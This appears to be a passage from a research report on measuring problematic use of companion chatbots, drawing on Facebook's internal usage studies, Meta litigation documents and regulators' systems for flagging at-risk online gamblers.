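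Greater willingness to share personal matters with the chatbot went with slightly higher well-being among people who used it for purposes other than companionship (0.08), but with lower well-being among companionship users (0.08 − 0.38, or −0.30). For companionship users, well-being was more closely related to how much they confided than to how intensively they used the product.

This doesn't show that confiding harmed them, since unhappy people have more to confide. Diyi Yang, whose laboratory ran the study, goes further in a summary published by Stanford (2026), saying "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The experiments that added or removed AI use are better evidence for that claim than a single survey.

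The survey also asked how many friends and relatives people could talk to about private matters. People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and more willing to confide in them. Each standard deviation increase in the number of confidants was associated with a 0.49-point increase in well-being. In the same model, companionship users scored 0.22 points lower on well-being than other users.

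Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companion chatbots make up for a lack of friends. Among people with few confidants, companionship users did not appear to fare better than the rest. The study also found no sign that companionship use went with a larger drop in well-being for isolated people than for others, although Stanford HAI's headline for the study singles out "vulnerable users". The estimate of this difference is imprecise, so the effect of companionship use could still vary somewhat with the number of confidants.

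The share of people counted as companionship users depends heavily on how it is measured. When asked for their main purpose, 11.8% chose companionship. When asked to describe their relationship with their favourite chatbot, 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Among those who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of these conversations were romantic role-play, which a user may regard as entertainment.

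All three methods linked companionship with lower well-being, but the differences involving intensity and confiding were significant only when people had named companionship as their main purpose. A company therefore cannot assume that inferring users' purpose from their messages will work as well as asking them.

### Heavy users who are not lonely

Many people who use companion chatbots heavily have a satisfactory social life. *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025), the survey of 404 regular users discussed earlier, used an algorithm to sort participants into seven profiles according to their use, personality and social lives. One profile, called "fulfilled dependent users", contained 18% of the sample. These people had some of the longest sessions, but they were less lonely than average and said that chatbots had improved their dealings with other people.

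Three other profiles, which together made up 39% of the sample, had high loneliness, but none used chatbots more than average. People in one of these profiles had notably short sessions, although they had gone to chatbots for company and distrusted other people. A company that contacted only its heaviest users would reach many of the fulfilled users and miss most of the people in these three profiles.

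The correlations across the whole sample are consistent with this. Session length and frequency correlated more strongly with problematic use (0.30 and 0.34) than with loneliness (0.10 and 0.05). Usage data is therefore a weak indicator of whether people control their use, and gives almost no indication of whether they are lonely.

Although these heavy users were labelled "fulfilled", their problematic-use scores were about as high as those of the "lonely moderate users" and higher than those of every other profile. A person can have good friends and still stay up too late with a chatbot. A company trying to prevent isolation probably doesn't need to focus on this group, but one trying to help people who struggle to stop should make it a high priority.

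The seven profiles are best read as illustrations. Liu and colleagues report a silhouette score of −0.04. This score measures how well an algorithm has separated its groups, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means many people would fit a neighbouring profile about as well as their own. Sorting real customers into these profiles would therefore put many of them in an arbitrary group.

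### How quickly attachment can appear

Some people become attached to a chatbot after very little use. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, some of whom supplied the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues later analysed. The study then had 110 of the 303 talk once a week for four weeks to a plain chatbot, which ran on a standard OpenAI model with brief instructions and no persona. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot on the scales they had already used for their own companions.

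In the fourth week, attachment to the new chatbot was 0.24 points below attachment to participants' own companions on a seven-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The difference had been almost as small after the first conversation (0.30 points) and had widened to 0.79 in the second week before narrowing again, so the fourth-week result doesn't show that four conversations are enough to build a relationship. Participants seem to have applied expectations from their existing companions to the new chatbot. By the fourth week 26 people had also dropped out, and those who stayed may have liked the chatbot more.

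The new chatbot did not fully replace the old companions. Participants expected to be less troubled by losing access to it, and they considered it less special. Since everyone in the study already used a companion app, the study also provides little evidence about how attachment begins in people new to these apps.

People scored higher on attachment and dependence if they thought the chatbot could remember, plan and control itself, if they felt as comfortable with it as with a friend, and if they were highly engaged. Hwang and colleagues measured engagement by asking people how actively they took part in the exchange, which differs from the minutes or messages a company counts. An account with only four sessions might belong to someone who is already attached, perhaps because their previous companion app has closed.

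### Logs, messages and surveys

Many of the more informative signals are harder for a company to collect than hours of use.

| Signal | Where a company could find it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, session length and time of day | Usage logs | Weak guide to purpose and loneliness |
| Repeatedly leaving and coming back | Usage logs over several months | Price changes or new features can also bring people back |
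| Type of chatbot or character chosen | Account records | Role-play can look like a search for support |
| Emotional purpose and confiding | Message content | Very common on companion apps |
| Deferring to the AI or turning away from people | Message content over many conversations | Rare, and easy to confuse with role-play |
| Motives, loneliness and number of confidants | Survey | Many users will not answer |
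| Loss of control and harm to sleep or work | Survey, or messages that mention it | Users may hide or fail to notice it |

The choice of character is an easy signal to overlook. Two of the 12 people with visible harm in the donated conversations were talking to a Character.AI character called Psychologist. A company can count visits to such characters without reading the conversations, but it could not tell from the count whether a visitor was in distress, curious or writing a story.

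To learn more, it would have to analyse messages. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three openly available language models could recognise the 14 overreliance behaviours, giving the models up to five messages on either side of the one in question. For 12 of the behaviours, results from at least one version of the test met the researchers' standard. Treating the AI as a real companion, the most widespread behaviour, only just passed. Several of the best results were for behaviours that only a few people had shown, so the models might do worse with new users. One in five test examples was positive, a much higher proportion than in ordinary conversations, so false alarms would be more common in ordinary use.

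The models failed to detect any cases of two behaviours: having no need to talk to other people, and returning to the chatbot despite trying to stop. The annotators had found only five examples of the first and one of the second. These behaviours are among the closest to isolation and problematic use, so a detector that reads messages may be weakest on the behaviours a company most needs to find. Usage logs could help with the second, because someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app leaves a clear record even if they never tell the chatbot that they want to quit.

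Companies have to ask users about their motives, and Suh, Hadley and Saha recommend doing so. They also suggest monitoring conversations for a shift towards emotional use. The first suggestion has better support, since motives predicted problematic use a year later. The researchers measured emotional purpose only once, so they could not observe a shift. They also relied on what people said about their purpose, and the Character.AI survey shows how far this can differ from what a language model finds in their chats. A company could test the second suggestion by asking a sample of users about their purpose every few months and comparing the answers with their messages and later problems.

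Such a test would require access to some of the most private things people write. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a company could reuse the resulting profiles to personalise its product or increase engagement. A list of users who say that nobody else understands them would help a safety team decide whom to support, but also help a sales team identify the customers least likely to cancel.

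## What social media companies found in their own usage data

In 2018, Facebook's researchers compared what users said about their lives with a full record of what they did on the site, which few people studying chatbots can do. People who struggled to control their use spent only a little more time on Facebook than others did, and they rated the site as more valuable.

### Problematic use in Facebook's logs

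Cheng, Burke and Davis, all researchers at Facebook, surveyed 20,505 American users for *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) and matched their answers with server logs from the previous four weeks. They counted use as problematic only if a person reported both serious harm and a loss of control, because someone who chooses to stay up late on Facebook may not have a problem. Harm meant losing sleep to Facebook very often or always, serious damage to relationships, work or studies, or a very negative effect on life overall. Loss of control meant having little or no control over time on the site, or being very worried about missing posts.

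About 3.1% of users met this definition, after weighting to correct for who answered the survey. The researchers called the figure an upper bound because stricter definitions require more symptoms. But the survey could not reach people who had left Facebook for good, and some of them may have left because they could not control their use.

The researchers then compared people with and without problematic use who were similar in age, gender, number of friends and length of membership. The effect size *d* is the difference between the two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

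| Measure | People with problematic use, compared with others | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on Facebook | 21.6% more | 0.28 |
| Separate hours of the day with a visit | More | 0.24 |
| Rating of how valuable that time was (survey) | 9.1% higher | 0.24 |
| Messages sent | 62.7% more | 0.20 |
| Notifications acted on | Larger share | 0.18 |
| Number of sessions | 13.5% more | 0.16 |
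| Sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. | Larger share | 0.16 |
| Temporarily deactivating the account | 2.6 times as likely | 0.16 |

These are all small effects. If time on Facebook follows a bell curve in both groups, a *d* of 0.28 means that a randomly chosen person with problematic use will have spent more time on the site than a randomly chosen person without it in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. On the same assumption, only about one in 20 of the tenth of users who spent the most time would have problematic use. The number of messages sent separates the groups less well than time spent, even though people with problematic use sent 62.7% more messages and spent only 21.6% more time, because message counts vary so much among ordinary users.

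A group that spends more time on a platform can even be less likely to report problematic use. Women in the survey spent 16% more time on Facebook than men, yet men were 1.4 times as likely to report problematic use.

People with problematic use spent a smaller share of their time on the News Feed, the scrolling list of posts, and a larger share looking at profiles. The share they spent on videos was no larger. They were 36.7% more likely to have sent more messages than they received. Cheng and colleagues point out that these patterns do not fit the popular picture of someone scrolling for hours without meaning to.

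People who had been through a breakup in the previous two months were 2.4 times as likely to report problematic use, which would put their rate at around 7%. People who had recently moved to a new city were about twice as likely to report it. Late nights on Facebook may have contributed to some of the breakups, so the direction of causation is unclear. Life events are only part of the explanation, because people with problematic use still sent more messages after the researchers controlled for these events.

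### Why satisfaction is a poor safety check

At Facebook, users in difficulty rated the product as more valuable than other users did, and the gap in ratings was nearly as large as the gap in time spent. A product team therefore could not have relied on a survey of how much users value the product to show that heavy use was nothing to worry about.

Cheng and colleagues considered whether these people were justifying their habit to themselves. They doubted it, because people doing that should also have rated their interactions on the site as more meaningful, but these people didn't. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since someone might feel a need to justify the hours without finding the interactions more meaningful. The researchers suggested instead that people can get real value from something and still be unable to control their use of it.

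The definition may also have produced part of the gap. Being very worried about missing important posts counted as a loss of control, and people who worry about missing posts presumably value them. The gap might have been smaller if the definition had covered only people's control over their time.

Whichever explanation is right, users who report high satisfaction can still have serious problems. The people who valued Facebook more were also more likely to have shut their accounts and come back. Many of them would appear as loyal users in a 30-day retention figure.

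### Remembered use and logged use

Most outside researchers have to ask people how much they use a product. Ernala, Burke and colleagues (2020) tested ten common ways of asking in *How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* They asked each of 49,934 people in 15 countries one of the questions and compared the answers with Facebook's logs.

The correlations between reported and actual use ranged from 0.23 to 0.42, so even the best question explained only about 18% of the variation in actual use. Answers that people felt sure of were no more accurate. People generally overestimated their time and underestimated their number of visits. When asked how many hours a day they typically spent on Facebook, they answered four on average, but the logged average was 1.3.

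People who used Facebook more were less accurate on most questions about time, as were teenagers and young adults. Multiple-choice questions reduced these differences, but 73% of people still chose the wrong answer on the best one about time.

This bears on the finding by Suh and colleagues that problematic AI use is more closely related to emotional purpose than to self-reported frequency. The correlation between problematic use and self-reported frequency was 0.44. Dividing that figure by the correlation between reported and actual use corrects it for random error. If people remember AI visits as badly as Facebook visits, where reported and actual use had a correlation of 0.42, the corrected figure would be 0.44 ÷ 0.42, or 1.05, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

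Either people remember their AI use better than their Facebook use, or the errors in their reports are not random. For example, people who feel their use is out of control may also overreport how often they use AI, which would inflate the correlation. Facebook's logs avoid that bias, and they showed only a weak link between time spent and problematic use. Better measurement of frequency is therefore less likely to overturn the finding about purpose, but only chatbot logs could settle the question.

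Access to such logs usually depends on the company. A settlement that Meta, Facebook's parent company, reached in August 2026 may create an exception. Platformer reports that the settlement requires Meta to share data from consenting users with an independent research foundation.

### Separating wanted from unwanted use

A log records how long someone used an app but not whether they wanted to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) presents a way to estimate the difference between actual and wanted use. In the experiment, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so the data did not come from a social media company.

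The economists paid a random group to cut down on social media for about three weeks. Use fell by roughly 39% and stayed below the control group's level for weeks after the payments ended. This suggests that social media is habit-forming, meaning that using it today makes a person want it more later.

In one experiment, a random group received a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no payment for using it. Their app use fell by about 16%. People who always did what they had planned would gain nothing from such a tool, since they could stop without it. A person who sets a limit for tomorrow shows that they expect to use the app more than they now think they should.

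The economists combined these results in a mathematical model of habit and temptation and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. This is higher than the 16% fall partly because of habit, since an unwanted half-hour today makes another one more likely tomorrow. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use.

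The 31% is a share of time, so it does not conflict with the 3.1% of Facebook users who had problematic use. Someone who regrets 20 minutes of scrolling each evening adds to the first figure but falls far below the threshold for the second. Much unwanted use may therefore come from people whom screening for serious harm would miss. A company that adds a feature and sees time on its app rise by 5% cannot tell from that figure whether people got more of what they wanted.

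### How the definition changes the numbers

Facebook's internal figures included milder problems. Much of what the public knows about these figures comes from lawsuits, especially Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other companies. The lawyers chose which passages to quote, and Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) accuses plaintiffs' lawyers of citing the company's documents selectively to mislead.

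According to the brief, an email to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, summarised the 2018 survey as finding mild problematic use in 55% of American users and severe problematic use in 3.1%. The plaintiffs argue that this makes the published "upper bound" of 3.1% false. The paper states its criteria, and the figure is correct under them. But a reader told that 3.1% is an upper bound would not guess that the company had also found mild problematic use in more than half of its users.

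A second survey in 2019 covered 42,000 people in several countries and put problematic use at 12.5%. Another 11% reported frequent harm but only sometimes lacked control. The researchers had changed the questions since the earlier survey, which found 3.1%, so the increase does not show that the problem had grown. *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* (Raychoudhury, 2021), by Meta's head of research, explains that the new survey also asked about guilt. In notes on the internal slides about this measurement strategy, Meta added that some questions presumed a problem, such as one asking how often people found it difficult to manage their time. The share of users counted as having a problem can be 3%, 12.5% or well over half, depending on the threshold, and a company has to choose a threshold before it can judge how well any signal works.

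The second survey linked problematic use to frequent checking, total time and passive use late at night. According to the notes, the aim was to find a few behaviours that correlate with problematic use, not to build a predictive model. The notes also include the caveat that someone who sleeps badly may open Facebook because they are awake. Facebook relied on people's own accounts of harm, whereas a gambling company can at least see how much a customer has lost.

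Facebook wanted people to have more sessions, a behaviour also linked to problematic use. Lieff Cabraser quotes an internal finding that people with more sessions were more likely to report sleep problems. In December 2020, a senior data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience warned colleagues that "driving sessions" encouraged the company to make its products more addictive without making them much more valuable. The scientist compared the effect to slot machines, which keep people playing by paying out unpredictably. The message shows that someone inside the company had recognised that a growth target could also be a warning sign, though it doesn't prove that more sessions harmed anyone.

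### Project Mercury

Meta had planned an experiment, Project Mercury, that could have shown whether its products affected well-being. Meta intended to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and to compare them with people who kept using them. The survey company Nielsen would help collect questionnaires, and Meta would add its own logs and data from participants' phones.

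In a Meta pilot study, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta then ended the project. School districts allege in court filings that the company buried causal evidence of harm, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

Meta agrees it stopped the study but disputes the reason. Its spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters, in a story carried by MTV Lebanon, that the method was flawed. According to Fast Company South Africa, he argued that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". People who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting only because they expect to.

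This is a reasonable objection, since nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop beliefs from affecting what people report afterwards. Still, Meta must have known this when it designed the study. Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring outcomes that beliefs influence less, and the phone data might have provided some. Some employees were not convinced by the objection. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect.

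A one-week pilot is not enough to establish that Facebook causes depression, but it was a good reason to run the month-long version, which would have been much more informative whatever the result.

The same objection applies to the experiment that blocked AI assistants for two weeks, but expectations are a less convincing explanation there. If a general belief that quitting is healthy had shaped participants' answers, they would probably have reported better broader well-being as well as less loneliness, but only loneliness improved.

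### Compulsive use in the documents released in 2026

Courts released more internal documents in 2026, including a 2018 proposal by Facebook researchers for a public audit of features that might create unwanted habits, such as autoplay, notifications of "likes" and endless scrolling. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* reports that a related document listed lost engagement as a possible downside. Meta never carried out the audit. A spokeswoman said other research had led to changes such as parental controls and a setting that pauses teenagers' notifications overnight.

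The campaign group Tech Oversight (2026) lists slides from 2019 that describe teenagers as unable to switch off from Instagram even when they want to. It also lists a 2020 exchange in which employees compared Instagram to a drug and themselves to "pushers". One of them later testified that the remarks were sarcastic, according to Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs*. The surveys are better evidence than these remarks, which have received a lot of attention.

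The most relevant survey is Project MYST, which Meta began in 2023 to follow 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. It distinguished teenagers who used Instagram out of habit, without quite meaning to (37% in early results quoted by Lieff Cabraser), from those who felt unable to control their use (28%). The two groups would look much the same in a usage log, although a reminder might be enough for the first group and the second might ignore it.

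According to testimony in Los Angeles in February 2026, teenagers who had been through stressful events were less able to regulate their use, which resembles the earlier finding about breakups. ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026) also reports that parental supervision had little effect. But parents may impose limits mainly on children who are already struggling, so a survey could find no difference even if the limits helped.

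In another internal analysis, 43.3% of teenagers opened Instagram at least once a week between midnight and 4 a.m., but only 4.1% spent 18 minutes or more on it during those hours. The share of teenagers a marker identifies therefore depends heavily on its threshold. Among teenagers with problematic late-night use, two-thirds started a session from a notification, so the company was helping to produce the behaviour that might have warned it of a problem.

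### Addiction and problematic use

Meta's executives accept that some people have problematic use but deny that this is addiction. Raychoudhury made the distinction in 2021, and Duffy reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, repeated it in the Los Angeles trial. Mosseri contrasted clinical addiction with using something "more than you feel good about", and gave the example of watching a Netflix show late into the night. Meta and Google lost the case, according to Fortune (2026).

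The distinction is scientifically sound because there are no agreed criteria for diagnosing Facebook addiction. Cheng and colleagues avoided the word "addiction" because a diagnosis would need a mental health professional. In a 2022 survey of more than 1,000 clinicians conducted for Meta, 85% of those in the United States thought that social media could be addictive, but their professional opinion does not establish diagnostic criteria.

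But Mosseri's description is much milder than the definition his company's researchers had published, which requires serious harm as well as a loss of control. A person who watches one show too late and regrets it would not meet that definition. A company also doesn't need to settle whether someone has a disorder before helping them. Turning off late notifications might help a user who loses sleep almost every night and says they can't stop.

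The two sides also disagree about causes. *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health* (Swift, 2026) reports that a Meta vice-president at a trial in New Mexico denied that social media causes teenagers' mental health problems, but had to address documents showing that many teenagers felt little or no control over their use of Instagram. He could be right, since feeling unable to stop is not the same as becoming depressed. A former Facebook safety executive told a Tennessee court that Meta's definition of problematic use is deficient and lacks data, according to Law360's *Meta's View Of 'Problematic Use' Has Holes, Ex-Exec Testifies*.

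### What carries over to chatbots

Facebook's method of linking surveys to logs should work for any chatbot company that surveys enough people. At a rate of 3.1%, Facebook's sample would include about 600 people with problematic use. OpenAI linked about 400 survey answers to usage records. At the same rate, these would include only about 12 such people, too few to detect effects as small as those Facebook found.

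Several of the markers don't depend on a feed. People can open a chatbot at three in the morning, return to it in many separate hours of the day, or close an account and reopen it. The warning about satisfaction should also apply to chatbots, because people can likewise value a chatbot and be unable to stop using it.

The findings about messages are harder to apply to chatbots. Facebook users with problematic use messaged more, but they were writing to friends, so some of their extra messages were social contact. Messages to a companion app may replace that contact. On Facebook, sending more messages than one receives may also suggest that friends are not answering, but this marker is lost with a chatbot because it answers every message.

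A breakup may be easier to detect in chatbot conversations. Cheng and colleagues had to ask about it in a survey, but many people will tell a chatbot about it the same evening.

Other findings depend on an audience or a feed. Like counts, friends' profiles and the pressure to look perfect have no close equivalent in a private conversation with a chatbot, so the fall in social comparison in the Mercury pilot is weak evidence about ChatGPT. The fall in loneliness is more relevant, especially since blocking AI assistants also reduced it. The comparison with slot machines only partly applies to chatbots, because their users can count on a reply, whereas Facebook users don't know whether anything new is waiting. A companion app that sends unprompted messages would restore some of that uncertainty.

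The estimate that 31% of social media use comes from poor self-control could be much too high or too low for chatbots, particularly those people use for work. A chatbot company could begin to estimate its own figure by letting a random group of users set daily limits and measuring how far their use falls.

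## What online gambling shows about revenue from customers at risk

A gambling company's gross revenue is what its customers lose, which is their stakes minus their winnings. This makes gambling the clearest case for measuring how much of an industry's income comes from people in trouble. Several countries also require gambling companies to look for these people.

France's gambling regulator, the ANJ (2026), receives the records of every player account with a licensed online operator or with the two national monopolies, which run the lottery and horse betting. In May 2026 it announced that an algorithm had flagged about 600,000 people in these records as very likely to have gambled excessively in the second half of 2025. They made up 8.7% of registered players and produced €1.2 billion in gross revenue, or 60% of the total.

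The flagged players made up 8.7% of players and produced 60% of revenue, while everyone else made up 91.3% and produced 40%. On average, a flagged player therefore brought in about 16 times as much as another player, or roughly €2,000 against €130 over the six months. If operators persuaded the flagged players to halve their losses, gross revenue would fall by 30%.

Operators themselves had identified only 89,000 people in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024 but just 15% of the regulator's figure of 600,000. The loss of revenue gives them a reason not to look too hard, but they may also reserve the label for more severe cases. The ANJ considers the gambling of 300,000 of the 600,000 so clearly excessive that operators must identify them soon. It also cautions that the algorithm cannot give the exact number of problem gamblers.

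### How spending enters the risk score

The 16-fold difference would mean little if the regulator had simply defined excessive gamblers as the people who lose most. The ANJ's *Algorithme d’identification des joueurs excessifs* (2026) gives the full formula, which uses 23 indicators calculated over six months and sorted into five groups. Each group has a score that usually falls between 0 and 100.

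| Group | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Financial activity | Deposits, net losses, cancelled withdrawals | 10 |
| Account history | Periods of self-exclusion, number of accounts | 3 |
| Frequency | Days and hours with any gambling | 1 |
| Betting activity | Number of bets, sudden increases | 1 |
| Self-set limits | Raising or repeatedly changing one's own limits | 1 |

The algorithm multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and divides by ten. The threshold for excessive gambling is 24.

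Financial activity has 10 of the 16 units of weight. The formula divides a player's net loss by their average deposit to give a number of "lost deposits", rather than using the total loss in euros. A player who deposits €10 at a time and loses €500 has lost 50 deposits, as has one who deposits €1,000 at a time and loses €50,000. The ANJ, which does not know what players earn, uses this figure as a rough guide to how much a loss matters to them.

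The main part of the financial score is

√(deposits + 2 × chasing + 3 × lost deposits).

"Chasing" here is a points total for making three deposits within 24 hours, with more points for deposits closer together. Suppose someone makes 144 evenly spaced deposits of €5 in six months and loses all of them. This part of the score is √(144 + 432), or 24, which is enough on its own to reach the threshold, after a loss of €720. Someone who deposits €50,000 once and loses it gets √(1 + 3), or 2. The algorithm mainly flags people who repeatedly deposit and lose money, whatever the sums.

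The link with revenue still follows partly from the definitions. A player's total loss is the number of lost deposits multiplied by the average deposit, so people with many lost deposits will usually have large losses too. Flagged players were therefore almost certain to lose more than others, but the size of the difference was a real finding.

Luck also inflates the difference. A person who makes 100 evenly spaced deposits and loses them all gets 20 for this part of the score, while someone with the same habits who breaks even gets 10. Winners are therefore more likely to stay in the unflagged group, and their winnings reduce the revenue from that group. As an extreme example, suppose ten people have identical habits, but six lose €100 each and four win €50 each. The operator keeps €400. If a rule flagged only the losers, they would account for €600, or 150% of revenue. The real distortion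 is much smaller because the score includes other behaviour and luck partly evens out over many bets, but it still raises the 60% figure.

There is independent evidence that the score detects more than bad luck. According to the ANJ's annual report (2026), the regulator compared the scores of 1,244 online gamblers with their answers to the Canadian Problem Gambling Index, a nine-item questionnaire. The report describes the algorithm's performance as good but gives no error rates. The financial score predicted the questionnaire results better than the other four did, which supports giving it the most weight. However, the questionnaire also includes questions about money, such as whether people bet more than they can afford to lose.

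Classifying players by questionnaire alone and then looking up their losses would give a cleaner measure of revenue from people at risk. In *Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin*, a Focus Gaming News interview from before the algorithm's release, the regulator's president put problem gambling's share of turnover at more than 38% across the whole sector, including 21% from excessive gamblers. The sector includes casinos and lottery tickets sold in shops, so the gap between this figure and the algorithm's 60% doesn't measure how much the algorithm's estimate is inflated. Even at 38%, people with gambling problems would be a major source of income.

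### From account data to contact with a customer

The industry looks for "markers of harm", which are behaviours more common among people whom gambling is harming, such as depositing again straight after a loss or cancelling a withdrawal to keep playing. The accountancy firm PwC produced a set of 22 markers in 2017. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, a review of research on account data, reports that PwC used a year of transactions from 10,635 customers of four large online operators in Britain.

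A detection system calculates the markers for each customer, combines them into a score and assigns the customer to a risk level, which determines how the company responds. The company might email a customer at moderate risk and phone one at higher risk to suggest a deposit limit or a treatment service. In the most serious cases, it can close the account.

Regulators agree more closely on what to monitor than on when to act. The Gambling Commission's *Section B* (2023), part of its guidance for online operators, requires British companies to monitor seven kinds of indicator: spending, patterns of spending, time, gambling behaviour, contact from the customer, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account details. CEN's *Online Gambling* (2024), a draft European standard, lists nine markers but sets no thresholds and recommends no responses. It does not list chasing losses as a separate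 marker because experts did not agree on a definition, whereas the French formula defines it precisely.

British operators must monitor customers from the moment they open an account. The Gambling Commission does not want operators to overlook signs of harm while they wait for a pattern to emerge, and it warns that many have set loss thresholds too high. Operators must also protect customers as well at night as during the day, because the customers at highest risk are much more likely to gamble then. In March 2025 the commission fined Corbett Bookmakers about £686,000, partly for failing to recognise that a customer who had staked £23,674 in 13 days might be at risk.

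French law requires operators to identify people who gamble excessively and help them moderate their gambling. The ANJ's *Affaire n° 2026/031* (2026) describes an unnamed operator that kept treating such people as good customers. Inspectors scored all of the operator's players for the six months to March 2024 and examined the 30 with the highest scores. The regulator's sanctions committee found that the operator had misjudged the risk of 29 of them, failing to flag six and rating the other 23 too low. Together the 29 lost €683,355, an average of about €23,600 each.

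The company had also failed to give 25 of these players adequate support. Some had received only automated emails, which the committee ruled insufficient for their level of risk. Of the 30 players, 24 continued to receive bonuses and gifts, worth €43,966 in total. The company argued that it was not obliged to stop these rewards. The committee disagreed, because bonuses encourage people to gamble and the company had a duty to help these players control their gambling. The company has since promised to stop monthly loyalty bonuses for players at levels 2 and 3 of its risk scale.

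In its defence, the company said the players' average losses had fallen by 28% from the 90 days before it took measures to the 90 days after. This is weak evidence that the measures worked, because a company tends to step in when a customer is losing unusually heavily, and such losses often fall afterwards even if nobody does anything. A comparison with similar players whom the company had not contacted would have been more convincing.

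The committee fined the company €500,000, about 2.6 times its net gain from the players concerned. The regulator had estimated that the company's revenue from all its excessive gamblers was €189 million in 2024, though the company disputes the method. If the estimate is roughly right, the fine was tiny compared with that revenue. The committee also rejected the claim of a structural failure, because the inspectors had picked the most extreme cases and had not compared them with other players at risk.

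### How accurately account data identifies problem gamblers

Thirty days of account data can identify many people with serious gambling problems, but produces many false alarms. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites and linked their answers to their accounts. The researchers then trained models to recognise people who scored 8 or more on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, the usual cut-off for a serious problem.

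The best model using only account data had an AUROC of 0.752. If you picked one high-risk and one lower-risk customer at random, it would give the high-risk customer the higher score about 75% of the time. On Facebook, total time spent would rank such a pair correctly only about 58% of the time. This comparison slightly favors the gambling model, because it combined many variables rather than relying on one. The gambling model's most useful variables were age, deposits per active day, average stake and days since the last bet.

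Models trained on six months of data did no better than those trained on 30 days. This supports the British rule against waiting, since a company can make a reasonable estimate within weeks of someone joining.

The errors matter more when a company has to decide whom to contact. According to Heirene and colleagues' research summary, the models found 65–76% of high-risk customers, but only 33–50% of the customers they flagged were high-risk. The second figure would be lower on a site where fewer people had a serious problem. The researchers recommend using the results to offer proportionate support, not to label anyone a problem gambler. A wrongly flagged customer loses little by receiving a message about deposit limits but could reasonably object to having their account closed.

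Adding two survey questions improved the AUROC to 0.850. Asking how many gambling accounts people held made little difference by itself (0.758), while asking how satisfied they were with their gambling raised it to 0.837. Some of this improvement may come from people answering the satisfaction and problem-gambling questions in the same survey, since a bad mood could have affected both sets of answers. A follow-up study could test whether satisfaction also predicts problems that appear months later.

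A chatbot company that asked a similar question would have to find out what the answers mean for its own users, because among Facebook users high ratings were associated with problematic use.

The number of accounts still matters because each operator sees only the gambling a person does on its own site. The French online market had 6.1 million active accounts in 2025 but only 4.2 million players. The ANJ's formula scores a person separately at each operator, so someone who spreads heavy losses over three sites may look like a moderate gambler on each. A person who divides their evenings between two companion apps would be just as hard to spot.

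### The lack of shared benchmarks

Nobody can say which detection system works best. In *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*, Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers and companies test their systems on different customers, with different definitions of risk and different measures of success. The systems also use different numbers of markers, from fewer than ten to more than 100.

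Companies advertise accuracy of 80%, 87% or more than 90%, but these numbers can be almost meaningless. If 10% of customers have a problem, a system that never flags anyone is right 90% of the time. A buyer also learns little from an accuracy figure unless the company tested the system on customers whose data it had not used in development. A system that works for one brand may do worse at another, or at the same brand a few years later.

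Ghaharian and colleagues propose standard datasets, clearly defined tasks and agreed measures, so that different systems can be compared on the same test. Without these standards, an operator can choose whichever system is cheapest and easiest to install and still claim to protect its customers.

Spanish law required operators to detect risky gambling but let each one define it. In the ANJ's annual report, the head of the Spanish regulator says that nearly two-thirds of operators flag fewer than 1% of their players, while six flag more than 4%. Their customers may differ, but a gap that large is probably due in large part to where each operator sets its threshold.

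Spain is now building a single mechanism that all operators will have to use. The work started from 506 medical diagnoses of people treated for gambling addiction, whose betting records the regulator already held. France checked its formula against a questionnaire instead. People in treatment are more likely to have severe problems, so the two countries' systems may disagree about milder cases even if both work as intended.

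A common benchmark would not solve every problem. As Ghaharian and colleagues note, operators rarely know a customer's finances, and a €500 loss might be trivial for one person and a month's rent for another.

### What carries over to companion apps

Money lost to a gambling site is a cost to the customer even if they can afford it, and the company records the exact amount. An hour with a chatbot may help someone, harm them or make no difference, so chatbot companies have no equivalent of the financial data, gambling's best group of markers. They do have data on how often people use their products. The ANJ found that frequency of play was a good predictor by itself but added only a little once the algorithm had the financial data.

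Time can still be useful alongside other information. *Using machine-learning algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* found that session length was among the best predictors, along with deposits per session and the amount bet per day. But a longer gambling session usually gives people more chances to lose money, so the same number of minutes should be a weaker warning on a chatbot.

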